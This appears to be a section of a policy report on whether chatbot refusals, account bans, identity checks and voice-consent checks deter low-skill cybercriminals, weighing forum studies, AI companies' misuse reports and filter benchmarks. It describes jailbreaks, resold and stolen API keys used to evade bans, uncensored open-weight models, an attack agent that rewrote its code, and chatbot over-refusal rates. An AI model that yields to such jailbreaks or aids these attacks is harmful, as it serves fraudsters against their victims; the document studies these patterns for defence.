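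Voice-cloning services could require proof that the speaker agrees. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six services for *AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Four had no technical check and asked only for a ticked box or a similar promise that the user had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI did more to prevent misuse. A service can, for example, make the speaker read out a sentence it chooses. A tick box would not have stopped the Canadian 16-year-old who cloned a girl's voice, but he could not have produced a recording of her reading that sentence unless he had first cloned her voice on a laxer service.

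### What members of cybercrime forums do with AI

Nobody has counted how many low-skill members of cybercrime forums use AI. Three studies come closest, and each measures something different.

| Study | Material | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads from many forums, November 2022 to December 2025, with a later sample up to July 2026 | Topics, and what members say about using AI |
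| Dupont and colleagues | 163 threads from 21 forums, January to July 2025 | Attitudes, uses and doubts |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on the dark-web forum Dread, 2018 to January 2026 | Mentions of AI |

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for words connected with AI. They sorted the threads by topic with software and read about 3,200 of them, some chosen at random. They also had an AI model look for threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. It labelled 106, but the researchers read these and found that its specific labels were almost always wrong. The study's findings on beginners therefore rest on the researchers' own reading.

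They found that beginners got little out of AI for hacking. Members who could already program used chatbots as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, to fix errors and write routine code. Those who couldn't program did not know what to ask for, and one member wrote that without the basics "you won't know what part of the code broke". When one user explained how to disguise malware with an AI model's help, another replied that a security analyst would need only an hour a day to deal with malware like that.

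Beginners also had easier options in the forums' many ready-made scripts and in booter services, which had sold attacks to people with no skill for years. If a chatbot refuses to help a beginner, he can go back to these older tools. Because of this displacement, a refusal may prevent misuse of the chatbot without preventing the attack.

AI made more difference to fraud and schemes for earning small sums online. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that attracts advertising, write e-books and keep up conversations in romance scams. One said he answered victims in real time with a cloned voice, though he had first spent money on a computer and software. Most other threads on voice cloning for fraud discussed news stories. The gains in romance scams were uneven, and some members complained that lonely men now talked to chatbots instead and that the rest had become suspicious.

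Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched Dread for 32 AI-related expressions and found them in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total. The hacking community accounted for 62% of these, while the communities on bank fraud and money laundering had eight mentions between them. Mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month afterwards. The researchers conclude that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, which is too strong, since even in the hacking community about 99 posts in 100 mention no AI tool. But the low figure doesn't show that few members use AI, because someone who writes scam emails with a chatbot has no reason to say so.

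### Do they name refusals and bans as obstacles?

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, judged that about 40% of their 163 threads involved no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use. They rated threads rather than members, so the figure is not the share of members with low skill. The most common theme was the misuse of mainstream products, and about half of that theme concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards. Members ranked models by how easily the safeguards could be bypassed, with DeepSeek among the easier and Claude among the harder.

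According to Hughes and colleagues, jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024, and those that forum members did find usually worked for a few days or a week. Jailbreaks in the 2026 sample were also more elaborate. This makes jailbreaking harder for beginners, because a method they read about on a forum has often stopped working by the time they try it.

By contrast, the specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* said that people with little skill could easily jailbreak mainstream models. One described would-be fraudsters asking themselves, "Why don't I just do it?" Both accounts may be right, because a scammer may need only one compliant answer, while a person building malware needs many in a row and has to notice when one is wrong.

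Bans and usage limits have led forum members to sell access to chatbot accounts and services for getting round bans. Many buyers want them because they hit their limits quickly. One advertisement reproduced by Dupont and colleagues offers a Google subscription for $80 a month that normally costs $250. At that price, the limit barely deters anyone who is making money. But Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in 2026 in sellers who took payment for Claude access that didn't exist. Beginners who can't tell which sellers are genuine face this obstacle in addition to the AI companies' own restrictions.

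Some members also worry about being watched. One told others to treat each new chat as if the police had summoned them to an investigator's office. Situational prevention tries to raise this perceived risk, though only 3.2% of the passages that Dupont and colleagues coded were about it. Members distrust criminal products too, suspecting that some are police traps or steal customers' data. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police flood the market with bogus tools to encourage this distrust.

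Hughes and colleagues see compelling evidence that safeguards work. It is good evidence that people notice the safeguards and lose time to them, but weaker evidence that crime falls, because forum members who have found a reliable method have good reason to keep quiet about it, and frustrated members may commit the same fraud without AI. Hughes and colleagues reply that people would normally sell a working method as a product or guide, and they found hardly any for sale. But they studied open forums and could not see private groups. Dupont and colleagues also point out that some posters may be undercover security analysts.

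They suggest using the price of fake nudes on forums as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, since a high price implies that the pictures are hard to make. A seller in spring 2023 charged $1 for one picture and $75 for 90. The nudify websites that Gibson and colleagues studied charged an average of $0.64 in August 2024. If price is a fair measure, these pictures were already easy to make in 2023 and had become easier by August 2024.

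### Beginners who got far

The clearest cases of low skill come from the AI companies' own investigations. In 2025 Anthropic banned a person who had used Claude to develop, market and distribute several kinds of ransomware, which he sold on dark-web forums for $400 to $1,200. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes the company's view that he seemed to depend on AI to develop the ransomware. Anthropic also found remote workers in a scheme run by North Korea who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English. With Claude's help they passed technical interviews at reputable companies and kept the jobs.

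These workers fit the definition of unsophisticated actors better than most criminal hackers do, but a state backed them, so a few refusals would not have made them give up. Their requests were also hard to refuse, because honest employees ask for the same help, such as explaining some code or tidying up an email to a manager.

A ransomware attack in July 2026, which the security firm Sysdig named JadePuffer, used an AI agent that rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A Sysdig specialist said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that it did not encrypt the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. Such errors could leave the attacker unpaid, but the victim would still lose the data.

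Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop summarised the finding as state hackers losing their skill advantage over lone criminals. One of Anthropic's examples is a French-speaking criminal who used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code. He carelessly exposed the address of one of his own servers, but somebody who can run such a system is well beyond this report's definition of an unsophisticated actor. The case is better evidence that AI multiplies the output of people with some skill.

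The report also shows a limit of account bans. Members of the same criminal network stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the AI company, such misuse at first appears to come from a paying business. Most beginners cannot use this workaround until someone sells them a stolen key.

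### Attempts that failed, and the selection problem

AI companies do stop some misuse attempts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean malware campaign that the company disrupted automatically. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes people who pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into the Gemini chatbot and got safe responses. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that the groups it had banned were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out.

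All of these accounts come from companies describing misuse they caught. They leave out undetected misusers and, usually, people who gave up after one refusal, who are the people friction is meant to stop. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Companies also have reasons to publish dramatic cases, which make their investigators look vigilant and their models powerful.

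The same problem affects Anthropic's statistics. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, and accounted for about 8% of the variation. ITPro reports that the least skilled used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

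These accounts are poor evidence that skill hardly matters any more, because the researchers included only those with enough detail to identify the techniques, and a beginner who got nowhere leaves little detail. Suppose 10,000 beginners and 100 experts try to build malware with a chatbot, and 1% of the beginners and half of the experts get far enough for a detailed file. The files then describe 100 beginners and 50 experts, all of whom did well. A reader would see that most successful attackers were beginners and would think that beginners and experts succeed about equally often, although an expert was 50 times as likely to succeed.

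The companies could correct this by publishing how many accounts their systems refused or banned, how many of those users tried again, and how many succeeded. They could also compare misuse across models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company credits safeguards for the lack of cyber misuse on Mythos. That may well be the reason, but misusers may also have found the older models good enough.

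Counting total harm would avoid the selection problem, at the cost of losing sight of who caused it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, took 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, and compared roughly a year before ChatGPT's release with a year after it. Their model is

reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × (1 after the release, 0 before) + β₃ × time since the release

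where β₂ measures a sudden jump and β₃ a change in the trend. Reports increased, according to Hughes and colleagues. But the model attributes to ChatGPT anything else that changed at about the same time, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before. Reports can also rise because more people learn where to send them. And even a real effect of AI would not show whether beginners or experienced criminals were responsible.

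### How close the substitutes are

People whom ChatGPT refuses can turn to a chatbot sold for crime, a resold account or an uncensored model, meaning an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The chatbots sold for crime have mostly been disappointing. Many are mainstream models accessed through a bot that adds a jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. The apparent developers of one such product admitted on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". This helps safeguards, because a company that fixes the jailbreak or bans the seller's account cuts off all the seller's customers at once.

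Uncensored models are beyond that kind of control. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. Removing the safeguards used to take specialist knowledge, but a tool released in late 2025 does it with a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

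As with image models, deleting the originals would achieve little because other accounts hold the copies. The copying is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed versions. Hugging Face could act against those accounts, but one has already disappeared from the site and other people still hold copies of its models.

Ease of use seems to matter more than supply. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models, and coincided with the growth of a service that makes models simple to install. So the theory of small obstacles appears to hold for these developers, who already had plenty of models but used them more once installation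 became easy. The evidence is only that the two trends coincided, and 10a Labs relied on one AI classifier whose accuracy it did not measure.

Beginners can use some of these applications. 10a Labs found 110 that mention Telegram, where users need only type a message. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 188 web-based AI applications and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. Many of those 52 were for sexual role-play. They also found experienced members of underground forums giving newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own alternative to a criminal chatbot.

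Their download figures probably overstate criminal use. One model on their list has more than 19 million downloads, but it is an ordinary base model that its developer released without safeguards, and most people who downloaded it probably had no criminal purpose. Likewise, 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

Neither study tested how well local models perform criminal tasks. Forum members in 2025 thought these models were much worse than commercial ones. One said that a model on a home computer would never give "even 1%" of the speed, power and depth. That is surely an exaggeration, but others agreed that local models were slower and weaker. The gap matters for long programming tasks, but much less for fraudulent emails. Even a small model can write those, so local models are already a close substitute for commercial ones in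 producing text. Refusals by commercial models to write scam messages may therefore delay a fraudster briefly without reducing the number he sends.

By autumn 2026 the gap for hacking seemed to be closing too. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Forum members had complained about both substitutes a year earlier, when the open models were too weak and the resellers were often cheats.

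The Cambridge study's advice to policymakers was "don't panic", but its data end in July 2026, two months before the rise. Its account of how AI affects cybercrime holds up better than the advice. The Centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, much as Hughes and colleagues had expected AI to intensify existing methods. The warning does not show whether the attackers are beginners or established criminals who now get more done, and the two groups call for different measures. Refusals and bans might still stop some beginners. The Centre's remedy for both groups is to protect the targets, since it said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

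### Costs to everyone else

A filter that blocks nudify tools barely affects honest users, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a nude image from a stranger's photo. Chatbot filters can affect many more honest users, since misusers are a tiny minority of the people who ask about passwords, malware or debt letters.

Suppose that one in 1,000 requests on such subjects is malicious, and that a filter blocks 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter would block 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 honest ones, or about 11 honest requests for every malicious one. A developer could cut the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1%, which would bring the ratio to about one to one, but probably only by letting more misuse through.

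Wrongful refusals were common in some early chatbots. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and one version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Newer filters can do far better on a narrow subject. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), filters aimed mainly at chemical weapons cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. Fraud and hacking are harder to filter because thousands of programmers a day need code that logs into a remote computer, while few people need instructions for a nerve agent.

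Identity checks let a security professional prove who he is once and then work without refusals, but users give up some privacy because they have to trust the AI company with their documents. The check is presumably easier for an employee of a known firm than for a student, a hobbyist or a researcher in a country the company doesn't serve. A criminal who has stolen a corporate account passes the check with his victim's credentials.

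Tighter limits on open-weight models would also hinder researchers. The Cambridge team sorted its forum threads with an open-weight model on its own computers, partly to keep sensitive data about identifiable people in-house. Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs needed public access to uncensored models to count them. If a host removed every such model from view, the trade would be harder to measure, and copies of the models would still exist.

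Requiring proof of consent for voice cloning imposes a much smaller burden. Most honest customers want to clone their own voice or that of an actor they have hired, and the speaker can read out a sentence in a few seconds. People who have lost the ability to speak and want to rebuild their voice from old recordings can't do this, so a service would need a slower process for them, with a person checking the documents.
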